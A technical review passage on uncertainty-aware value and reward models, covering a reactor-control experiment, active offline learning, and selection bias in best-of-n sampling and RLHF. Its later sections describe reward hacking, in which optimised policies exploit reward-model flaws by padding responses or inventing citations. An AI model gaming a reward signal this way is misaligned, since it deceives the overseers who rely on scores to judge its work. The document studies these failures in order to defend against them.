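Chan and colleagues avoid bootstrapping by fitting their SVGP critic to observed returns. Their experiment is the most complete test of an inducing-point value model. The task is to start up a simulated polymerisation reactor by adjusting the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The controller must bring the polymer concentration to 100 kg/m³ while holding the reactor at 350 K. The data are about 20,000 records from 100 start-ups by conventional controllers with varied settings. The coolant could range from 280 to 400 K, but in every recorded run it stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, less than 4 percent of the available range.

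The main version of the critic has a Matérn kernel with smoothness $5/2$ and 500 fixed inducing points. It was trained on 95 runs and tested on the other five, where it explained 97.8 percent of the variance in returns and its 95 percent intervals contained 94 percent of the returns. These intervals include the noise in individual returns, so their coverage does little to show whether the epistemic uncertainty alone is well calibrated.

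To control the reactor, a numerical search picks the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises

$$\mu(s,a) - \kappa\,\sigma(s,a),$$

less a small penalty for changing the settings, where $\sigma$ is the epistemic standard deviation. With $\kappa = 0$ the controller trusts the mean alone. They ran each rule 15 times, with five separately fitted critics and three sequences of measurement noise, and counted a run as failed if its total reward was below 6,000. The best recorded start-up had scored 12,327. The table also shows an older method, which combines a critic made of decision trees with an autoencoder, a network that penalises actions it cannot reconstruct well.

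| Critic and rule | Failed runs | Median reward | Lowest reward | Highest temperature | Steps far from the data, first 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, mean only | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | −261,752 | 568 K | 80% |
| Matérn, $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 13,398 | 356 K | 7.5% |
| Squared-exponential, mean only | 15 of 15 | 4,267 | 3,703 | 360 K | 80% |
| Squared-exponential, $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,378 | 13,327 | 356 K | 48% |
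| Trees, no penalty | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | −2,782 | 375 K | 45% |
| Trees with autoencoder | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 12,411 | 364 K | 35% |

When the controller used only the mean of the Matérn Gaussian process, it typically raised the coolant to its 400 K limit after about ten hours, and the reactor overheated out of control. No training data lay near that action, so the critic predicted its prior mean, which was the average return in the training set. An unfamiliar action therefore gets a higher prediction than any familiar action predicted to be below average. The trees failed less often without a penalty, so a Gaussian process's return to its prior mean can be especially dangerous when the controller ignores the variance.

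The held-out runs could not have revealed this problem, because their actions came from the same narrow range as the training data. Coverage on logged data shows that the intervals are about right for actions like those past controllers chose. An optimiser chooses different actions, searching for those with the highest predictions.

The two kernels also show that critics with similar coverage can perform very differently in control. The squared-exponential critics, whose inducing points moved during training, also had 94 percent coverage and explained 97.9 percent of the variance. With the Matérn critics, none of 60 runs failed at $\kappa = 0.5$, 1, 2 or 3. With the squared-exponential critics, 12 of 15 runs failed at $\kappa = 0.25$, and for $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 2 the controller typically spent all of its time after hour 20 outside the region covered by the data. At $\kappa = 1$ it changed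 the coolant temperature by about 4 K at every step. Even at $\kappa = 3$ it settled 2 K above the target temperature, compared with 0.2 K for the Matérn version.

The Matérn results do not show that the size of $\sigma$ was right. There were no failures with either $\kappa = 3$ or $\kappa = 0.5$, and using $\kappa = 0.5$ has the same effect as using $\kappa = 3$ with every standard deviation divided by six. The steep rise in $\sigma$ away from the data, from a median of 4.3 on the held-out runs to about 481, prevented the failures. The height of that rise depends on the fitted kernel variance, not on any observation in those regions.

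Chan and colleagues also derive a bound on how much worse the controller could perform than past practice. Ignoring the penalty for changing settings, the expected loss in discounted reward is at most $2\kappa\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is averaged over the past controllers' actions in the states the new controller visits. If this average were 4.3, with $\kappa = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound would be 258, compared with a value of about 500 for perfect steady operation. The bound assumes that the true value lies within $\kappa\sigma$ of the mean at every state visited, including at the chosen action, which is hard to guarantee when a search picks the action from hundreds of candidates.

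They acknowledge the study's confounds. They chose $\kappa = 3$ using the squared-exponential critics on the same three noise sequences used for the reported results. The two Gaussian process versions differ in their inducing points, software and training schedule as well as their kernel, so the kernel may not explain the difference in their results. The trees also received input features that the Gaussian processes did not. Every run used one simulator with the same starting state and reactor parameters. Even if the 15 runs were independent, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 percent, and the runs are not independent because they share critics and noise sequences.

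### Exploring where the value is uncertain

*Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses the variance for the opposite purpose. Instead of avoiding uncertain actions, the agent starts from a fixed dataset and seeks out states whose value is uncertain, in order to collect a limited amount of new data there. The main theorem covers an agent that can query the state with the largest posterior variance in each of $T$ rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's expected return falls short of the best policy's by at most

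$$C\,\sqrt{\Gamma_T/T}\;\Big(\frac{L}{1-\gamma} + \beta_T\Big), \qquad \text{where } \beta_T = \sigma\sqrt{2\Gamma_T + 2\log(1/\delta)} + B.$$

$\Gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ observations could give about the value function, $B$ limits the function's complexity under the kernel, $L$ depends on how abruptly transitions change between nearby states, and $C$ is a constant. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a value function that fits the kernel, transitions that change smoothly, independent Gaussian noise of known variance in the targets, and finite uncertainty after the initial data.

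From this, Roy and colleagues conclude that about $1/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ new transitions are enough to get within $\epsilon$ of the best return, while learning from fixed data alone needs at least about $1/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that would mean 10,000 times fewer transitions. The last step of the proof allows up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ transitions per round, which would raise the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from two to three. The stated rate holds only if each round adds one transition, as in the algorithm they describe.

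A more serious problem is bootstrapping. The proof uses a standard confidence bound for observations of the form $V^*(s)$ plus noise, where $V^*$ is the value under the best policy. But the targets are $r + \gamma\mu(s')$ plus noise, where $\mu$ is the Gaussian process's own current mean. If $\mu$ is wrong, so are the targets, and the confidence bound does not apply.

The guarantee also weakens quickly with dimension. For the experiments' default Matérn kernel, $\Gamma_T$ grows like $T^{d/(d+5)}\log T$, where $d$ is the number of state variables. Since $\beta_T$ grows like $\sqrt{\Gamma_T}$, the bound is roughly proportional to $\Gamma_T/\sqrt T$. This does not shrink as $T$ grows when $d \ge 5$, and the simulated robots in the experiments have at least 11 state variables.

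The experiments also do not use the algorithm that the theorem covers. The theorem concerns the exact posterior, while the experiments use an SVGP with 5,000 to 25,000 inducing points. The proof contains no term for that approximation. In practice, the agent also cannot jump to the most uncertain state. It begins at the normal starting position and mostly follows its current policy. In exploratory steps, it simulates 32 possible actions and takes the one whose next state has the most uncertain value.

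Roy and colleagues tested the method on 16 standard simulated tasks after deleting most of the initial data. On the navigation tasks they removed whole regions and kept 7 to 10 percent of the data. The table shows their normalised scores, averaged by type of task.

| Tasks | Initial data only | Plus random exploration | Plus exploration by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot locomotion (6) | 38.3 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
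| Point mazes (6) | −6.2 | 50.2 | 134.7 |
| Ant-robot mazes (4) | 62.7 | 57.8 | 76.4 |

On the locomotion tasks, random exploration achieved nearly all of the improvement. The large gains over random exploration came in the mazes, where reward is rare and the deleted regions left obvious gaps. But the random baseline took uniformly random actions throughout, while the uncertainty-based agent followed its policy most of the time, so part of its advantage may come from travelling further. A fairer baseline would follow the same policy and take random actions only in the exploratory steps.

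These results support using the variance to separate visited from unvisited states, but they do not test whether its size is accurate. Roy and colleagues call the uncertainty calibrated and show that it fell as data accumulated, but with fixed kernel settings it would have fallen in the same way whatever the rewards were.

Modelling the environment instead of the value function avoids bootstrapped targets. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) predict the next state and reward with sparse Gaussian processes, deep kernels or ensembles. They give the agent a bonus for actions expected to reveal most about the environment. They prove that this bonus fades to zero as the model learns, whereas a bonus for prediction error can persist wherever outcomes are random.

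### Updating the model as data arrive

An agent that collects its own data needs to update its value model repeatedly. An exact Gaussian process can absorb a new observation by adding a row and a column to its kernel matrix, but an SVGP normally has to return to the full dataset and take more optimisation steps. Maddox, Stanton and Wilson (2021), in *Conditioning Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes for Online Decision-making*, remove this need with online variational conditioning. Their method replaces the old data with $M$ invented observations $\hat y$ at the inducing inputs, chosen so that they would produce exactly the current $q(u) = \mathcal{N}(m, S)$. Their noise covariance $\hat\Sigma$ and values are

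$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} = S^{-1} - K_{uu}^{-1}, \qquad \hat y = \hat\Sigma\, S^{-1} m.$$

The first equation subtracts the information in the prior from the information in the posterior, leaving the information that came from the data. The model then combines the invented observations with the new batch into one small dataset and computes the posterior directly. If the prior variance is 1 and an inducing point has mean 1.60 and variance 0.20, the formulas give an invented observation of 2 with noise variance 0.25. These values match the actual observation and noise in the first table about Gaussian processes, so no information is lost in this case.

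When the inducing points fit the data poorly, the update preserves the error. In the one-observation example with the inducing point in the wrong place, SVGP gave a mean of 1.30 and a variance of 0.214. The method would replace the real observation with an invented value of 1.65 and a noise variance of 0.27, although the real observation was only as informative about that location as a measurement with a noise variance of about 2. Later updates cannot correct this overconfidence because the method has discarded the real observation. Maddox and colleagues give a similar warning about models whose $m$ and $S$ are poorly optimised.

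The inducing points must also move as the agent reaches new states. The method selects the new set with the greedy largest-variance rule described earlier, weighted by the noise. On a protein dataset, this gave lower errors than randomly resampling the points. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the method first applies a Laplace approximation to each new batch, which adds its own error.

These experiments tuned the parameters of simulated robots' policies, a search problem in which old observations stay valid. They do not cover a difficulty with value models, where old returns become misleading when the policy changes. With fixed inducing points, fixed kernel settings and Gaussian noise, each batch adds a separate term to the information about $u$. A developer could therefore store one $M \times M$ matrix and one vector per batch, about 2 MB for $M = 500$, and subtract them once the batch's policy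 is out of date.

### Value models for mathematical reasoning

The closest work on language models uses an ensemble rather than a Gaussian process. In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) study a search in which a language model writes several possible next steps of a solution, a value model estimates how likely each partial solution is to end in a correct answer, and the search continues from the best ones. They used Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained the value model on 50 attempted solutions to each training problem, labelling every partial solution by whether the attempt's final answer was correct.

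To the usual linear output they add an uncertainty term,

$$v = h^\top b + h^\top (W + W_0)\,\zeta, \qquad \zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $W_0$ is a fixed random matrix with ten columns and $W$ is a trained matrix of the same shape. Training pushes $W$ to cancel $W_0$ for hidden states like those in the data, so the random term stays large only for unfamiliar ones. At each step, the search draws one $\zeta$, selects the candidate with the highest $v$ and repeats until it has enough different candidates. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best.

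The table gives the share of problems for which at least one of the final solutions was correct.

| Solutions per problem | Independent attempts, no value model | Search with ordinary value model | Search with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

The ordinary value model helps greatly with one solution but does harm with 16, because the search keeps discarding good paths that the model undervalues. Accounting for uncertainty removes most of that harm, but the result with 16 solutions is still no better than independent attempts without a value model. With one solution, accounting for uncertainty gives a worse result than the ordinary search. A developer could avoid that loss by setting $\zeta = 0$, which restores the ordinary model.

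The gain may come from random selection making the solutions more varied, rather than from knowing which predictions are doubtful. Yu and colleagues did not test an ordinary value model with the same amount of random noise added everywhere. Ranking candidates by their mean plus one standard deviation did worse than ignoring uncertainty. They also report that uncertainty helped little on MATH, a harder dataset on which the value model was poor.

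For a fixed hidden state, the variance of $v$ is $h^\top A A^\top h$ with $A = W + W_0$. The Bayesian linear head has the same form, but here the covariance has rank at most ten. Mistral's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so moving it along any of at least 4,086 independent directions does not change the uncertainty. An SVGP with a kernel that responds to every direction would not have this limitation.

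The SVGP would add little computation. With 500 inducing points, each prediction takes a little over two million operations, while the language model takes about 14 billion to process a single token. But the SVGP would need to draw the values of all the candidates jointly, as the ensemble does by sharing one $\zeta$, because partial solutions to the same problem have highly correlated errors. It would also need a logistic likelihood and some way to avoid counting every step of one solution as a separate outcome.

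To be worth using, an inducing-point Gaussian process would have to match 87.5 percent with 8 solutions and exceed 90.8 percent with 16, a score that can be reached without a value model. It would also have to beat an ordinary value model with added random noise. Developers could test its intervals by completing the same partial solution 100 times, which estimates the true chance of success with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Yu and colleagues completed partial solutions four times each to find which could lead to a correct answer. With many more completions, including some from partial solutions that the search selected, developers could measure the intervals' coverage where the value model is actually used.

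## What happens when a policy is optimised against the estimate

Best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning both search for responses that the reward model scores highly. Even if the model's 95 percent interval contains the true reward 95 times in 100 for responses fixed in advance, it can miss the true reward nearly every time for responses the search selects, because the search selects partly for large positive errors in the score.

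### The error of the winning response

Suppose a policy draws 1,000 responses of equal quality, and each score has an independent standard normal error. The highest-scoring response is then the one with the largest positive error, which averages 3.2 standard deviations. The 95 percent interval around that score extends only 1.96 standard deviations below it, so the interval almost never contains the true value.

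When responses differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the two parts. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, $e$ the standard deviation of the errors specific to each candidate, and $\kappa_K$ the average maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. The winner's score then overstates its quality by an average of

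$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K.$$

An error that all candidates share moves every score by the same amount, so it cannot affect which candidate is selected. Correlation between errors therefore reduces the overstatement. The table shows this for 1,000 candidates with a total error variance of 1.

| Correlation between errors | Overstatement, equal quality | Overstatement, quality varies with $s = 1$ |
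|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.31 |

Correlated errors are less helpful when only some candidates share them. If the reward model overrates one style of writing, the search will favour that style, and drawing more responses will not average the error away.

Hu and Tang tested their model on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. For the first-round rewrites they kept, the measured gain overstated the true gain by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 questions and 3.2 with 64. Hu and Tang's model, adjusted for the selection of apparent improvements, predicted average overstatements of 9.0 and 3.8 points, though it missed by several points in individual settings.

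A developer can protect against selection with a simultaneous bound, which holds for all candidates at once. For a single response, a 95 percent lower bound lies 1.64 standard deviations below the score. A bound that holds however the errors are correlated has to lie 3.9 standard deviations below for 1,000 responses and 5.3 below for a million. A Gaussian process models the correlations, so a developer can draw the errors of all candidates jointly from the posterior and find a tighter margin. With a correlation of 0.9 between all pairs, the margin for 1,000 responses falls from 3.9 to 2.6. But if every candidate has the same standard deviation, subtracting the margin makes the claim about the winner more reliable without changing which candidate wins.

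Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar bound for searches in which each new candidate can depend on earlier scores, as happens in reinforcement learning. The bound requires that the errors stay centred on zero, with tails no heavier than assumed, whatever the search has already found. Once a policy has found a flaw in the reward model, the errors no longer meet this condition.

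### Why a correct posterior would need no correction

In principle, a Gaussian process accounts for selection. Its posterior mean pulls each estimate towards the prior, and if the prior and likelihood are correct, the winner's posterior interval is as reliable as any other. In the example with independent errors and $s = e = 1$, the best of 1,000 scores averages 4.6. A model given both standard deviations halves the score to 2.3, which is the winner's average true quality. The uncorrected interval of 1.96 on either side of the score contains the true value only about a third of the time.

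This protection depends on the prior. A model with $s$ wrongly set to 2 would shrink the winning score only to 3.7 and still overstate the true quality by 1.4. An error of this size is plausible because kernel settings are hard to learn from comparisons.

Good calibration on ordinary data does not prevent this overestimation either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and calibrated on historical data but can overstate the result of the decision it predicts to be best by an arbitrarily large amount. The optimiser moves to a region that the historical data hardly cover, where the model has the wrong shape.

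### Deriving a penalty from the variance

Most uncertainty-aware methods subtract a penalty from the score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive its size by imagining an adversary who may replace the posterior $p$ for a response's reward with a more pessimistic distribution $Q$, at a price of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\}.$$

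If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the adversary's best choice is the same Gaussian moved down by some distance $d$. The divergence is then $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the adversary minimises

$$\mu - d + \frac{\beta d^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The minimum is at $d = \sigma^2/\beta$, and substituting it gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the weight that training places on keeping the policy near its reference, the model training starts from. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. The table compares two responses at $\beta = 0.1$.

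| Response | Mean | Stated standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.55 |
| B, uncertainty correct | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| B, uncertainty understated | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.75 |

With the correct uncertainties, training shifts the odds towards A by a factor of about 100,000. If the model underestimates B's standard deviation by half, training shifts the odds towards B by a factor of 7. Halving a standard deviation removes three quarters of the penalty, so this rule is more sensitive to errors in $\sigma$ than one that subtracts a fixed number of standard deviations.

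Searching over many responses makes such errors more likely to affect which response is chosen. Suppose 1,000 responses all resemble B, and the model understates the standard deviation of ten of them. Those ten score 1.75 and the others 0.40, so the optimiser always picks one of the ten. It therefore selects for understated uncertainty as well as overstated reward. With an SVGP, it could favour responses close to an inducing point, where the approximation can be overconfident.

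The variance penalty has one advantage over a standard deviation penalty. If part of the uncertainty depends only on the prompt and is independent of the remaining uncertainty, it adds the same amount to the variance of every response to that prompt, so its penalty cancels when those responses are compared.

The formula's coefficient is less principled than it looks, because Hahami and colleagues set the parameter that controls pessimism equal to the weight on the reference policy for simplicity, while acknowledging that the two have different roles. A second derivation in the same paper treats training as Bayesian inference about which responses are optimal and gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty raises the score. A skewed posterior adds further terms to either formula.

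If the aim is only to maximise expected reward and the posterior is correct, the variance should not matter. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows this for a reward model with a Laplace approximation over its last layer, where averaging the training signal over the posterior gives the ordinary policy update. A variance penalty therefore makes sense for a developer who wants to avoid bad outcomes or distrusts the posterior. However, a developer who distrusts the posterior is then relying on the variance of a model whose mean is in doubt.

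### Early results from best-of-n sampling

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* was an early test of such penalties on language models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the training labels and the final evaluation. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter model with a Laplace approximation over its LoRA adapters. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

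When responses were chosen by the proxy's score alone, the true score eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Subtracting a multiple of either the variance or the standard deviation reduced this fall, and the variance may have worked slightly better. An ensemble of proxies also did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble helped further. The results appear only as curves for several penalty strengths, so they show that the variance helped in choosing responses but not whether its size was right.

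### Penalties during policy training

Banerjee and colleagues used the variance differently. Instead of lowering a doubtful score, they made it harder for the policy to move towards doubtful responses, by replacing the training objective $r - \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ with

$$r - \sigma^2 \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are a response's probabilities under the new and reference policies. For each pairing of a language model with a source of rewards, they trained 80 policies with each objective. The table gives three of the seven pairings. "Risk" is the estimated probability that a trained policy does worse than the reference.

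| Policy and reward source | Mean true reward, ordinary / variance-aware | Variance between policies | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.076 / 0.012 | 29% / 5% |
| Mistral 7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 / 33.06 | 0.18 / 0.02 | 36% / 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12 / 32.13 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 39% / 16% |

The average reward hardly changed in any pairing, but the results became much more consistent. Only the GPT-2 experiment used an estimated uncertainty. In the others, a language model gave each response an interval, the training reward was a random draw from that interval, and the true reward was its midpoint. The noise was therefore independent, and its variance was known exactly.

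The consistency may also come from a stronger pull towards the reference policy, regardless of how the variances differ between responses. If $\sigma^2$ is usually above 1, the new objective restrains the policy more than the old one. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the scoring range from 1–100 to 1–10, which shrinks the variances, the reduction in spread fell from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to less variation in uncertainty between responses, but a weaker restraint would have the same effect. A comparison with a constant penalty of the same average strength would distinguish between the two explanations.

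A 2026 method uses uncertainty to change how much each response influences training. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, start from an algorithm that samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They illustrate its weakness with four responses, of which a padded one scores 20 and a helpful one scores 8. The padded response lifts the average to 9, so training discourages the helpful one. Their method multiplies each response's deviation from the average by

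$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_i},$$

where $\sigma^2_i$ is the response's noise variance and $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ estimates the real variation in reward within the group. If the padded response has a wide interval, its influence shrinks. But the formula keeps the unweighted average of 9, so the helpful response still gets a negative signal.

Pan and colleagues test the reward model only on fixed datasets. Among the half of HelpSteer responses with the narrowest intervals, predictions explained 54.3 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with 52.7 percent for the best rival methods and 35.7 percent for a random half. The intervals come from a separate set of rated responses, and their coverage is guaranteed only if new responses resemble that set. Policy training breaks this condition. Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their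 abstract, but they leave tests of trained policies to future work.

### Errors inherited from shared features

An uncertainty penalty cannot help if the model's reward estimate for a response is wrong but its uncertainty is low. This can happen when the features omit whatever makes the response bad. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* and an SVGP on frozen features both have this weakness, because they receive only the hidden state.

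Suppose the features record whether a response cites sources but not whether the sources exist. Real citations raise the true reward by 0.5 and invented ones lower it by 1.5. If 5 percent of the citing responses in the training data have invented sources, the model learns that citations add 0.4 on average, and with enough labels the standard deviation of that estimate might fall to 0.05. If the policy then learns to invent every citation, the model still adds 0.4 when the true effect is −1.5, an error of 38 standard deviations. More comparisons from the same distribution would reduce the standard deviation without correcting the error.

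Drawing several reward functions from the posterior would not expose the error, because every draw uses the same features. Afrin and Shihab prove a more general limit for panels of judges. The scores would be the same if any pattern of error shared by all the judges were instead part of the true quality, so no calculation on the scores alone, including a measure of disagreement between judges, can distinguish the two cases.

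*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with $n$ unbiased reward models whose errors are independent, the loss in true reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but it notes that models fine-tuned from the same base can share mistakes. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, averaging four judges reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. The combined method in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* uses a variance formula that treats reward models as independent. With four reward models as correlated as those judges, that formula would give a variance about 2.7 times too small.

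In another test, Afrin and Shihab combined five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Selecting by the plain average gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and selecting by an uncertainty-penalised score gave one for 13. This is no evidence of a difference, but the test had little power because the weak policy had produced a correct answer for only about 40 percent of the problems.

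Judges from different model families can also fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on the average verdict of four evaluators: the model itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then declined while the evaluators' average score kept rising. The experiment used no uncertainty penalty, so it tested averaging the evaluators' verdicts, not penalising their disagreement.

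### Can distance from the data catch these errors?

Defenders of distance-based uncertainty can reply that exploitative responses usually look unusual in other ways. Even if the features don't capture the flaw, the response may lie far from the training data, where a Gaussian process's variance is high. In the reactor experiment, penalising that variance prevented the failures that occurred when the controller relied on the mean.

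Yu, Wu and Block (2026) provide the strongest support from language models in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's hidden states on ordinary responses to GSM8K training problems. The network's error is low for familiar responses and tends to be high for unfamiliar ones, so they subtracted this error from the reward. The table shows accuracy after choosing among 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

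| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model, even on problems unlike those used to train it. But choosing the most typical response, without a reward model, worked nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two. So typical answers were more often correct than highly rewarded ones. The main experiments lack a comparison with majority voting, which also favours typical answers.

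The features mattered too. When a randomly initialised network replaced the reward model's hidden states, accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9 percent at 512 responses. A more powerful predictor also did worse than a simple one, because it reproduced the hidden states of unfamiliar responses too well. A Gaussian process with too long a lengthscale would similarly underestimate the uncertainty on unfamiliar responses.

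In Yu and colleagues' example, the penalty demoted a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format and promoted a short, correct one that followed it. Distance can detect that kind of error, but it would not detect the invented citations, because the model represents them much like real ones.

Success in best-of-$n$ sampling may also not carry over to training. In best-of-$n$, the candidates come from a fixed policy, so a penalty only has to reject the unusual ones. A policy trained against the penalised score can learn to produce responses that are close to the data but still wrong. If these undetected errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 among otherwise similar responses, choosing the best of 1,000 would overstate the reward by 1.6, and the penalty would not reduce this error.

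Finding hidden errors therefore requires information from outside the reward model. A developer can have people or a program check a random sample of the optimised policy's responses, without using the results to choose between policies. If the reward model's errors on those responses have a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 400 responses is enough to estimate the average overstatement to within about 0.1. Guaranteeing a limit on the error of every winning response is much harder. Afrin and Shihab's certificate for this was uninformative with 80 pairs of responses, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.
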